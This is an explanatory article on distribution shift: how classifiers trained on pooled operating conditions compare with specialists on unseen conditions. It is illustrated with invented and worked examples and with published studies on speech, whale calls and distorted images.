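# Mixed-condition training against specialised training: which neural classifiers cope with conditions they never saw

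## The question and how it is measured

A neural classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, sound clip or radio signal, and assigns it a label, such as "whale call" or "no whale call". The program is a network of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers run labelled examples (the training data) through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. The engineers then run other examples (the test data), which were not used in training, through the network. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly.

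Textbook exercises draw training and test data from the same source, but in real use the source changes. An underwater microphone picks up the same whale call faintly on one day and clearly on another, because ships, weather and the whale's distance vary. An operating condition is anything that affects the input but not the right answer, such as noise level, weather, or the make of microphone or camera. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis on how networks learn representations, uses the narrower term covariate shift where the inputs change but the correct labelling rule stays fixed, as happens when an operating condition changes.

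Someone who expects a classifier to face several operating conditions can train a specialist for each, using only data from that condition, or pool the data and train one mixed model. Speech engineers call the second approach multi-condition or multi-style training. Huang, Slaney and colleagues (2014), speech researchers at Microsoft, used the vowels "a" and "i" to explain the difficulty with pooling. If the boundary between the vowels is in the same place in two conditions, one model can serve both. But the boundary can also be clear within each condition and lie in a different place in each, so that the pooled data overlap. Then no single boundary is right unless the model can also identify the condition. Separate models avoid the overlap, but each one trains on only part of the data.

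The choice is harder when the classifier has to work in an unseen condition, one absent from its training data. No specialist for that condition is available, and the mixed model has trained on some variety, though perhaps not the right variety. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) compared ways to build a recogniser for spoken commands given to a drone over the noise of its own rotors. It tested them on the rotor noise of a drone that contributed nothing to the training data, and found that the choice of training noise mattered more than the choice of signal processing in front of the network. Experiments in other fields disagree about how far mixing helps, and comparing them requires the same measurements for all.

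### The train-test matrix

Studies usually present the scores in a table with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition. Each cell holds the score of that row's model on that column's test. The diagonal holds the scores of specialists tested on their own condition, and an extra row holds the mixed model's scores.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, built an early table of this kind for object recognition, using classifiers that were not neural networks. They trained a car classifier on each of six photograph collections, with the same number of examples from each, and tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks true cases above false ones. The score averaged 53.4% when training and test photographs came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from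 different ones.

Such a table is safest to read down the columns. Along a row, the difficulty of the test changes as well as the match between training and test, and the two effects are easy to confuse. In *Do Bioacoustic Foundation Models Hear Through the Noise?*, Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues (2026) trained whale-call detectors at three levels of signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the signal relative to the noise in decibels, where lower is harder. The detector trained on faint calls scored an average precision of 0.115 on faint calls and 0.180 on loud ones. It did better on loud calls because they are easier, and it still scored well below the detector trained on loud calls, which reached 0.421 on them.

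### Three measurements on an invented example

Suppose an engineer wants to detect a spoken command in recordings from an office, a street and a factory. The engineer trains a specialised model on each setting, and a mixed model on office and street recordings only, which leaves the factory as the mixed model's unseen condition. All four models get the same amount of training data. The accuracies below, in per cent, are made up.

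| Training data | Office test | Street test | Factory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96 | 70 | 58 |
| Street | 82 | 90 | 66 |
| Factory | 74 | 72 | 86 |
| Mixed (office and street) | 92 | 88 | 75 |

The gain from mixing is the mixed model's accuracy on an unseen condition minus that of a specialist trained on another condition. In the factory column, the gain is 75 − 66 = 9 points over the street specialist and 75 − 58 = 17 points over the office specialist. Reporting only the 17 means comparing the mixed model with the weaker specialist. Specialists can differ widely on real data. On one of Torralba and Efros's six collections, car classifiers each trained on one of the other five scored from 21.9% to 42.7%. A mixed model that scored 45% there would show a gain of about 23 points or about 2, depending on the specialist.

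The remaining gap is the mixed model's shortfall against the target specialist, the model trained on the condition the others never saw. In the factory column it is 86 − 75 = 11 points. The gain and the remaining gap always add up to the distance between the two specialists, which is 9 + 11 = 20 points if the rival is the street specialist. Mixing therefore recovered a little under half of what the street specialist lost by not having factory data.

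The accuracy loss from mixing is a specialist's accuracy on its own condition minus the mixed model's accuracy on that condition. It is 96 − 92 = 4 points in the office and 90 − 88 = 2 points on the street. The loss is negative if the mixed model is more accurate than the specialist.

The office specialist scores 96 in the office but only 70 and 58 in the other two conditions, while the mixed model's scores are more even (92, 88, 75). Even scores alone don't make a classifier good, since random guessing also performs equally in every condition. The better choice depends on how often the classifier will be used in each condition. If *p* is the share of office recordings in use and the rest are split evenly between street and factory, the office specialist averages 96*p* + 64(1 − *p*) and the mixed model averages 92*p* + 81.5(1 − *p*). The specialist has the higher average only if *p* is above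 roughly 81%. Below that share, the mixed model does better overall, even though it scores lower in the office.

The meaning of a mixed-training result depends on which conditions are in the pool. If the engineer had added factory recordings, the factory cell of the mixed row would show how much performance mixed training loses on a condition it has seen, not how much it gains on one it hasn't. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) tested pooled training both with and without the target task. Its models estimate how demanding a task is from eye movements, facial signals and body signals such as heartbeat. The tasks were a laboratory memory test, a driving simulator and two video games. Pooled training stayed calibrated on tasks in the pool, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often the model was right. When the target task was removed from the pool, the classifier's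 performance collapsed in some applications. A table that lists only "mixed" hides this difference because it doesn't show which conditions were in the pool.

### What "unseen" can mean

In the mildest sense of "unseen", the conditions are known and only their proportions are new. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write the training data as a weighted mixture, *P*train = Σ *q*d *P*d, where *P*d is the data from condition *d* and *q*d its share. In what they call subpopulation shift, the shares change between training and use, but every test condition had some share in training. Their example is a model that classifies land use from satellite images. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, though its training data included both regions.

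The next case is a new value between known values. A model trained at 0 and 20 decibels and tested at 10 has to interpolate. Testing beyond the training range, say at −10 decibels, is extrapolation. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, separated these cases with pictures of simple shapes, for instance by training on small and medium-sized objects and testing on large ones. They trained more than 2,000 models to predict properties such as size, shape and colour. When one property lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it, so a large object was predicted to be smaller. Predictions of the remaining properties stayed fairly accurate as long as only one property was out of range. This second result matters more for a classifier, which has to get the label right but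 does not have to identify its operating condition. Schott and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar values, such as small squares after training on small hearts and large squares, which are neither interpolation nor extrapolation in this sense.

In the hardest sense, an unseen condition is of a new kind, with no scale connecting it to the training conditions. The drone experiment shows how this differs from a new example of a familiar kind. Some recognisers had trained on the rotor noise of a different drone, others only on general background noise from a speech dataset. The recogniser trained on general noise got 72.4% right on the new drone. Adjusting it with unlabelled sound from that drone raised its accuracy to 75.7%, but the same adjustment lowered the accuracy of the rotor-trained models by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The new drone was apparently similar enough to the old one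 that the rotor-trained models had little left to adapt to.

Very broad training data could in principle include every condition a classifier later meets, so that only the proportions differ. Such a change in proportions is called subpopulation shift, and *Contextures* argues that it is the only kind of shift that needs studying for foundation models. These are large networks that developers train once on huge and varied data and then reuse for many tasks. The argument depends on how broad the data are for the task at hand. Jean-Labadye and colleagues point out that the foundation models for animal sound have been trained mostly on recordings made on land, and all four that they tested scored low on whale calls in continuous underwater recordings. The low scores may be partly due to faint calls that the human annotators missed, because a detector that found those calls would be marked wrong.

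### What makes a comparison unfair

The most common problem with these comparisons is unequal amounts of data, because pooling three datasets normally triples the amount of data along with its variety. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on speech from three mobile devices, both with and without equal amounts of data. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong words as a percentage of the words spoken, so lower is better.

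| Training data | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that device, 40 hours | 27.6 | 28.9 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, 40 hours in all | 28.3 | 29.7 | 26.9 |
| Mixed, 120 hours in all | 22.9 | 23.5 | 21.8 |

With equal data, mixed training did 0.7 to 1.0 points worse than specialised training, but with the full pool it did four to five points better. The 40-hour row isolates the effect of variety, while the 120-hour row is closer to what an engineer with all three datasets wants to know. The full-pool result is not evidence that variety caused the improvement, because the amount of data also increased.

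Training time raises a similar problem. One pass through 120 hours of speech updates the network three times as often as one pass through 40. Giving every model the same number of passes therefore trains the mixed model for longer, while giving every model the same number of updates means the mixed model sees each example a third as often. Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May (2023), in *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems*, avoided this by giving every model 30 hours of sound and 100 passes, however many sources the sound came from. Their networks clean up noisy speech, a task related to classification.

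Model size also affects the comparison, because a small network may be able to learn one condition but not four. In the same experiments, Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on either one source of speech, noise and room acoustics or four of each, and tested each network on new recordings from its own training sources. With four sources instead of one, the smallest network (1.5 million parameters) lost 30% of its improvement in speech quality, and the largest (21 million) lost 11%. Size does not fully explain the loss, since a network of 3.7 million lost only 10%, but a small mixed model is at a disadvantage against a specialist of the same size. Comparing one mixed model with a whole set of specialists is also uneven, because the set has several times the parameters and needs a person or program to pick the right specialist for each input.

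An unseen test condition may also closely resemble a training condition, and this becomes more likely as the training pool grows. A high score for the mixed model then shows only that the pool included a similar condition. Comparing the mixed model with the closest specialist, and not just an average one, reveals this. It also helps to hold out each condition in turn. Gonzalez and colleagues did this with five databases, and the results varied so much between rounds that they warn a researcher could pick the most flattering round and claim strong generalisation from it.

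Finally, a comparison may lack a target specialist. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on fields in Europe and tested in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so accuracy could fall because of the shift or because the task is harder. Only a model trained on the same amount of data from the test region can separate the two causes. Gonzalez and colleagues built their method on this idea and express the remaining gap as a percentage of the target specialist's score. In the invented factory column, the gap would be 11/86, or about 13%.

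The target specialist is only a yardstick. Nobody could have deployed it, because it is trained on data from a condition assumed to be unavailable, and Jean-Labadye and colleagues call the diagonal of their table an oracle for that reason. It can also be too high a standard, since a model trained only on factory recordings may learn a cue that works only in that factory and that no training elsewhere would teach. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for data that unfold over time, therefore compares against a model trained on the training and test conditions together. Koh and colleagues do the same for several of their datasets, partly because they rarely have enough test-condition data to train on it alone, and they concede that this yardstick may understate what was attainable. When the yardstick is a target specialist, part of the remaining gap can be the ordinary advantage of a specialist over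 a generalist, and Gonzalez and colleagues accept that their own measure cannot reach zero with only five databases.

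## An example worked by hand: one sensor with a shifting offset

The accuracies for the office, street and factory were invented. In a simpler problem we can calculate accuracies, which shows where each gain and loss comes from. A classifier uses one sensor reading, *x*, to decide which of two equally common classes is present. The reading is 0 for class 0 and 2 for class 1, plus normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 1. The operating condition adds an offset *c* to every reading, like a scale that isn't set to zero. Class 0 readings therefore cluster around *c* and class 1 readings around 2 + *c*.

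### The two thresholds

For a specialist trained at *c* = 0, the readings form two bell curves, centred on 0 and 2. The best guess for a reading is the class whose curve is higher at that point. Because the curves have the same shape, that is the class with the nearer centre, so the best rule is to choose class 1 when *x* is above 1. By the same argument, the best threshold at any known offset is 1 + *c*.

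A mixed model is trained on equal amounts of data from *c* = 0 and *c* = 2, without labels for which condition each reading came from. Half of its class 0 readings cluster around 0 and half around 2, while its class 1 readings split evenly between clusters around 2 and 4. The curve centred on 2 has the same weight in both classes, so it cancels out of the comparison. That leaves a curve centred on 0 for class 0 and one centred on 4 for class 1, so the best threshold is 2. No other rule based on *x* alone does better on the pooled data, so a large network with unlimited data would also learn this threshold.

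For a threshold *t*, a class 0 reading falls on the correct side with probability Φ(*t* − *c*) and a class 1 reading with probability Φ(2 + *c* − *t*), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal number is below *z*. Accuracy is the average of the two. If *d* is the distance between the threshold and the best one for that offset, this simplifies to

accuracy = ½ [Φ(1 − *d*) + Φ(1 + *d*)].

The values of Φ are in any statistics handbook. NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, from the US standards agency, lists the area between 0 and *z*, to which one adds 0.5 for a positive *z*. The accuracy is 84.1% at *d* = 0, 73.9% at *d* = 1, 57.9% at *d* = 2, 51.1% at *d* = 3 and 50.1% at *d* = 4. These five numbers fill the whole train-test matrix, in per cent:

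| Training data | Threshold | *c* = −2 | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, *c* = 0 | 1 | 57.9 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| Specialist, *c* = 2 | 3 | 50.1 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 84.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixed, *c* = 0 and *c* = 2 | 2 | 51.1 | 73.9 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 51.1 |

A target specialist scores 84.1% in every column, because the noise is the same at every offset.

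Mixing lowers accuracy by about 10 points at both training offsets. More data or a bigger network would not reduce this loss, because a reading of 2 usually means class 1 at *c* = 0 and class 0 at *c* = 2. At the unseen offset *c* = 1, the mixed model is about 10 points more accurate than either specialist, since its threshold happens to be the best one there. Its accuracy also varies less, never dropping below 73.9% between *c* = 0 and *c* = 2, while the *c* = 0 specialist drops to 57.9%. If a sensor runs only at those two offsets, the *c* = 0 specialist has the higher average accuracy only when more than about 61% of readings come from *c* = 0.

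The mixed model fails outside the training range. At *c* = 4, nearly every reading from both classes is above its threshold, so it almost always predicts "class 1" and is right about half the time. Its accuracy is one point higher than the *c* = 0 specialist's but about seven points lower than the *c* = 2 specialist's. At *c* = −2, the order of the specialists is reversed, and the mixed model is less accurate than the *c* = 0 specialist.

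In the formula, accuracy depends only on the distance *d*, so the curve of accuracy against offset has the same shape for every threshold, and training only sets where it is centred. Mixing moved the centre from 0 to 1 but did not widen the range of tolerable offsets.

### A second input that reports the offset

To handle a wider range, the classifier needs information about the condition. Suppose the device has a second output that gives *c*. Subtracting *c* from the reading removes the offset, so the best rule is to choose class 1 when *x* − *c* is above 1. This rule is right 84.1% of the time at every offset, including offsets far outside any training range.

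Whether a model learns this rule depends on its training data. A linear model chooses class 1 when *x* > *a* + *bc* and has to learn the two numbers *a* and *b*. For the data from *c* = 0, the threshold must be 1, so *a* = 1. For the data from *c* = 2, it must be 3, so *a* + 2*b* = 3 and *b* = 1. The pooled data therefore determine the correct rule.

With data from *c* = 0 only, *b* always multiplies zero, so every value of *b* fits equally well, however much data there is. Training usually adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, which here is always zero, so the weight on *c* stays where it started. If it started at zero, the result is the old specialist with its threshold of 1. If it started at a value that makes *b* = −1, the threshold at *c* = 2 is −1 instead of 3, and accuracy there is 50.1%.

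A more flexible network can still go wrong with the pooled data. Two offsets are enough to fix a straight line but not a curve. These three rules are equally accurate on the training conditions (accuracies in per cent):

| Choose class 1 when | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* > 1 + *c* | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| *x* > 1 + *c*²/2 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 50.1 |
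| *x* > 1 if *c* is below 1, otherwise *x* > 3 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 84.1 | 57.9 |

The last rule amounts to picking the nearest specialist. The training data does not favour one rule over another, so which rule the network learns depends on the network itself and the training algorithm.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what that choice tends to be. They used networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. The output is made of straight pieces, and outside the training range it became almost perfectly straight along any line leading away from the origin. The networks therefore failed to continue curved functions such as squares and cosines. They continued straight ones correctly only if the training data covered every direction around the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had been constant in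 training or had always had the same sign. Both problems occur with the sensor, because the reported offset is constant in the *c* = 0 data and never negative in the pooled data. Recording at many offsets on both sides of zero would come closer to meeting the condition. The paper's proof covers very wide networks that predict a number, so it applies to classifiers only by analogy.

The sensor is also a favourable case, because its correct rule is a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that a model generalises outside its data only if its form matches the process that generated the data. ReLU networks succeed on straight targets because they are made of straight pieces. On curved targets, extra data help only inside the training range. When Rocha and colleagues trained small networks of fixed size on the function *x*², going from 5 to 150 training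 points cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by putting the bends in better places. Beyond the data, the network continues along its last straight piece while the true curve bends away. If the second output were a temperature, and the offset grew with its square, a network trained at many temperatures would still go wrong somewhere above the hottest one.

Their criterion requires exactness, but a classifier can do well without it. If training on the pooled data gives *b* = 0.9 instead of 1, accuracy is 83.7% at *c* = 2 and 82.2% at *c* = 4. But the error in the threshold grows with the offset, and accuracy falls to 57.9% at *c* = 20.

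Most devices don't report their offset, but a model can sometimes estimate it from unlabelled readings, much as the drone recognisers adjusted to unlabelled rotor noise. If the two classes are equally common, the average reading is 1 + *c*, which is the best threshold. With 100 unlabelled readings, the average is typically off by about 0.14, and a classifier that uses it as the threshold gets 83.9% right at any offset. However, this method depends on the classes being equally common. If 90% of the readings in a new condition come from class 1, the average is 1.8 + *c*, and the accuracy in that condition falls to about 62%.

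*Context is Environment* (2023) divides methods for unseen conditions into those that train the network to discard all information about the condition and those that extract that information and use it. It argues that discarding removes too much of what the classifier needs. The sensor example supports this objection, because *x* − *c* is free of the offset but only a model that knows or estimates *c* can calculate it.

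### Why reweighted conditions are safe and new ones are not

There is one kind of change for which a mixed model has a guarantee: subpopulation shift, where only the shares *q*d of the training conditions change. If the classifier's error rate on condition *d* is *R*d, its overall error rate is

*R* = Σ *q*d *R*d.

The error on any reweighting of the training conditions is a weighted average of the errors on the individual conditions, because the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. It therefore can't be larger than the worst of those errors. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier or the number of conditions. It does require the true error rates, and if a network has memorised its training examples, its error on those examples can be much lower than its true error.

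The mixed sensor model is wrong 26.1% of the time at both *c* = 0 and *c* = 2, and therefore on every blend of the two. The *c* = 0 specialist is wrong 15.9% of the time at *c* = 0 and 42.1% at *c* = 2, so its error on a blend falls between those values, depending on the proportions.

The guarantee does not cover *c* = 1, even though 1 lies between the training offsets 0 and 2. At *c* = 1 the class 0 readings have mean 1 and variance 1. A blend of the two training offsets has mean 1 only if the shares are equal, and its variance is then 2, because the readings are clustered around both 0 and 2. The second input also rules out a match, because it is always 0 or 2 in training and never 1. A classifier could therefore do well at both training offsets and fail between them. For example, the rule *x* > 1 + *c* + 5*c*(2 − *c*) scores 84.1% at *c* = 0 and *c* = 2 but 50% at *c* = 1. Ordinary training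 is unlikely to find such a rule, but the bound doesn't exclude it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, use "interpolation" for this kind of reweighting, which is narrower than testing at a value between two training values. For extrapolation, they adopt an earlier proposal that lets some weights be slightly negative while the total stays at 1. A negative share of data makes no sense, so they apply the weights to the error rates. On the sensor, this kind of extrapolation does not capture the mixed model's error at *c* = 4, which is 48.9%. The model has the same error at both training offsets, so weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give 1.5 × 26.1 − 0.5 × 26.1 = 26.1%, as does any other pair that adds up to 1.

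Rosenfeld and colleagues then set up a repeated game. In each round a player chooses a model, and an opponent chooses a new weighting of the conditions to test it on. The player's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. With ordinary reweighting, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and training on all the data so far achieves that rate. With negative weights, no method can guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero if the opponent reacts to each choice. If the opponent has to fix all its weightings in advance, regret must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, and a version of pooled training with added random noise achieves that rate. Achieving it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless many famously hard problems also have one.

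So pooled training has the best possible worst case in both games. This gives only limited support for mixed training, because the proofs assume loss functions with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Pooled training also often fails in practice, and Rosenfeld and colleagues take this contrast between theory and practice as a sign that reweighting may be the wrong model of a truly new domain. Reweighting leaves out cases such as the sensor at *c* = 4.

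### When mismatched training data are better

Training data that don't match the test conditions can sometimes work better than data that do. Suppose the test is an equal blend of *c* = 0 and *c* = 2, for which the best threshold is 2. Training at *c* = 1 alone leads to the same threshold, and with little data it estimates that threshold more precisely. If an engineer has ten readings per class from *c* = 1 and puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages, it is typically off by 0.22. With readings drawn at random from *c* = 0 and *c* = 2, it is off by 0.32, because the readings in each class are more spread out. The mismatched data therefore give about a tenth of a percentage point more accuracy. With noisy images, too, training on a single well-chosen noise strength can work better than training on a mixture.

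*Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that such cases are not rare. González's thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), gives the details. The inputs were single numbers between −1 and 1, and González tried 31 distributions of them. For each pair of training and test distributions, the simulation averaged over 1,000 random labelling rules, so that no particular rule could favour one distribution. In 14% of the pairs, training on a mismatched distribution was usually better than training on the test distribution itself. In a similar simulation where the model predicted a number instead of a class, the figure was 21%.

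The gain from mismatched training data varied a lot. In one worked case, the expected error was 1.0429 times the noise variance with mismatched data and 1.0440 times with matched data, a difference of about 0.1%. When González searched for the best training distribution for a given test distribution, the improvement ranged from 0.5% to 46.3%. That search requires knowing the test distribution, so it can't help with unanticipated conditions.

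The learning method may also explain part of the gain. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) points out that earlier studies kept the method fixed, so mismatched data may only have made up for a poor method. The sensor example also keeps the method fixed, and putting the threshold halfway between the averages suits data from one offset better than data from two. The paper also shows that some families of yes/no functions can be learned from a training distribution that differs from the test distribution but not from one that matches it, even when the method is adapted to the data.

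The proportions of conditions in the training pool matter too, even when every condition is included. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. If studying one topic doesn't help with the other, and the error on each topic is inversely proportional to the time spent on it, then spending a share *q* of the time on European history gives a total error proportional to 0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*). This is 2.0 at *q* = 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 1.6, which is 20% lower, at *q* = 0.75. The first hours on a neglected topic bring the most improvement, so the rarer topic should get more than 10% of the time. If errors fall more slowly, with the square root of the time, the best share for European history is about 81%, and it reduces the total error by only 3%. For a mixed classifier, matching the expected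 proportions of conditions is therefore a reasonable default but usually not the optimum.

### When the rule itself changes

The sensor's shift is a covariate shift if the model receives *c* along with *x*, because the correct rule is then the same everywhere and only the inputs change. If the model receives *x* alone, the relation between input and label changes, which is called concept shift. For example, a reading of 2 means class 1 with 88% probability at *c* = 0 but class 0 with 88% probability at *c* = 2.

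Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out how concept shift affects ridge regression, a method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and penalises large weights. Let *β* be the true weights in training and *β*′ those at test time. Write *κ* for the length of *β*′ divided by the length of *β*, and *θ* for the angle between them. With no training data the model predicts zero, and its error is proportional to *κ*². With unlimited data it learns *β* perfectly, and its error is proportional to 1 − 2*κ* cos *θ* + *κ*². Unlimited data are therefore better than none only if

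*κ* cos *θ* > ½.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the penalty is tuned for the training condition, the error moves steadily from one value to the other as data are added. Below the dividing line, every extra training example makes the model worse on the test condition, for example when the weights keep their length but turn by more than 60 degrees. This never happens with the sensor, because even a badly placed threshold is right half the time. When some inputs vary more than others, the error can fall at first and then rise, because the model learns the less variable inputs last, and those may be the ones whose meaning has changed.

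Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They shuffled the less variable features between test images, so those features were no longer related to the label. When only a few features remained reliable, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. A specialist can therefore become less accurate in other conditions as it gets more data from its own, and the gain from mixing may change with dataset size.

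## Image recognition trained on every distortion but one

Blur, rotation, loss of colour and noise can all affect a photograph, but they don't fall on a single scale as the sensor's operating conditions did. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on single distortions and on mixtures, and compared them with people.

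The pictures came from ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 fine-grained categories. The team merged some of these categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog and chair, so a random guess would be right 6.25% of the time. Students in a dark room saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a flash of visual noise that limited further processing, and then clicked on the icon for one of the 16 categories. They made 82,880 choices across twelve kinds of distortion.

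An earlier version of the study had already shown that networks trained on ordinary photographs cope badly with noise. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) changed the brightness of each pixel by a random amount, drawn evenly from a range of ±0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. People's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, while that of VGG-16, the best of the three networks, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. At ±0.6 and above, the other two networks classified almost every picture as a bottle.

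### Specialists and mixed networks

In 2018 the team also trained networks on the distorted pictures. Each network was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, and started from random parameters. There were nine training conditions: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, a filter that keeps only fine edges, rotation, phase noise (which scrambles the positions of an image's wave components), uniform noise (the kind in the 2017 study) and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white). The strength of the distortion was chosen at random for each training picture from the levels used in the tests.

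Nine specialist networks trained on one condition each for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. Another nine networks trained for 200 epochs, eight of them half on uniform noise and half on one other condition, and the ninth on uniform noise only. Two mixed networks also trained for 200 epochs on all conditions but one, which was uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other.

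The table shows accuracy in per cent for part of the resulting train-test matrix. The tests used a medium strength of each distortion: ±0.35 for uniform noise, 20% of pixels for salt-and-pepper noise and 90 degrees for rotation.

| Training data | Colour | Rotated | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | 88.5 | 78.5 | 45.6 | no data |
| Colour only | 96.7 | 36.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
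| Rotated only | 90.8 | 89.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Uniform noise only | 8.1 | 8.0 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper only | 10.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Both noises | 10.2 | 8.3 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| All except uniform noise | 95.5 | 80.1 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| All except salt-and-pepper | 95.9 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 13.6 |

Every specialist beat the human observers on its own condition by 8 to 43 points, leaving aside salt-and-pepper noise, for which there are no human data. The people had about ten minutes' practice with each distortion, so these scores measure how well a network can learn a known distortion, not how well it copes with a new one.

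Outside their own condition, the specialists often did worse than the network trained on plain colour photographs. The two noise specialists were the extreme case, with the salt-and-pepper specialist scoring 10.2% on uniform noise and the uniform-noise specialist 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. Neither did much better on clean colour photographs. The program had turned their training pictures grey and cut the contrast to 30% before adding noise, so they had never seen a clean photograph at full contrast. They did beat the colour specialist on pictures at 5% contrast, scoring about 29% against its 13.1%, probably because they had trained on low contrast.

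The two mixed networks handled their eight training conditions well. On most conditions they scored within four points of the specialists, and on some they were slightly ahead. They trailed by about nine points on rotation, as did the one network trained on uniform noise when tested on that noise. Unlike the sensor's single reading, a picture usually shows which distortion it has, so one network can learn to handle several.

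Each mixed network was close to guessing on the condition it had never seen. On uniform noise, mixing gained 0.8 points over the best rival specialist, which was trained on salt-and-pepper noise. On salt-and-pepper noise, it gained 5.7 points over the best rival. The remaining gaps were 69 and 66 points, respectively. The guarantee about reweighted conditions implies that the network trained without uniform noise would score at least 74.7% on any blend of its eight training conditions at these strengths, but it does not cover uniform noise.

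Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distortions to the training data may not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible distortion. Their evidence is narrower than the number of networks suggests, because the only distortions they left out of a mixed network's training were the two types of noise. Both were very hard for networks that hadn't trained on them. Leaving out greyscale would have produced a small gap, because the network trained only on colour images already scored 87.8% on greyscale. The machine learning conference NIPS accepted their paper, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), and published the reviews. One reviewer found the failure on new distortions "unsurprising" and the success on greyscale more puzzling.

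### Training time and noise strength

The networks trained on two conditions did better than the 100-epoch specialists, both on the conditions they trained on and on a few they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the extra training time may explain most of this. Training on uniform noise alone gave 80.3% accuracy on that noise after 100 epochs and 89.8% after 200. With 200 epochs of training, adding a second condition lowered that accuracy to between 82.5% and 85.4%.

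The same check changes the estimate of how much mixing hurts performance. The mixed network whose training included uniform noise is 9 points behind the specialist trained for 100 epochs and 18 points behind the one trained for 200. The 18-point gap probably overstates the loss from mixing, since only about an eighth of the mixed network's pictures had uniform noise, the equivalent of 25 epochs.

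Doubling the training time on uniform noise left accuracy on the unseen salt-and-pepper noise unchanged at 6.2%, so unequal training time can't explain why training on one noise didn't carry over to the other.

The strength of the noise is a more serious problem. At 30% contrast, a picture's brightness runs from 0.35 to 0.65, a range of 0.3, while the uniform noise in the test spans 0.7. Training included even stronger noise, up to ±0.9, which turned 44.4% of pixels pure black or white. Half of the salt-and-pepper levels replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and the top one replaced 95%. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) objected that this noise was "vastly" more severe than the noise with which they found transfer.

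Very strong noise can also hide a partial benefit. The colour specialist was already at chance on both noises, and a somewhat more robust network could still have scored near 6%. In the 2017 study, the ready-made networks scored between 19% and 44% at ±0.1, which leaves more room to detect a difference. Testing the mixed networks on weak versions of the noise left out of their training would have been more informative than the single medium level in the table.

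### Why two similar noises differ for a network

Pictures with uniform noise and pictures with salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, which may be because people average over neighbouring pixels. At the tested strengths, the typical brightness error per pixel is about 0.20 for uniform noise and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise. Averaging over a patch of 100 pixels cuts both errors to about 0.02, which is small next to the picture's range of 0.3, so a viewer who does this would find the two kinds of picture about equally hard to recognise.

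The two kinds of noise distribute errors differently, though. Uniform noise changes almost every pixel by a moderate amount. Salt-and-pepper noise at 20% turns one pixel in five black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could therefore learn to ignore pure black and white pixels and rely on the others. Under uniform noise at ±0.35, that rule would ignore almost no pixels, and nearly all the pixels it relied on would be wrong.

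This explanation is a conjecture, and it covers only one direction. The uniform-noise specialist was trained on images with plenty of black and white pixels at the strongest noise levels, yet it still failed on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not determine the cause, but suggested the network's design, its training data and the training method as candidates.

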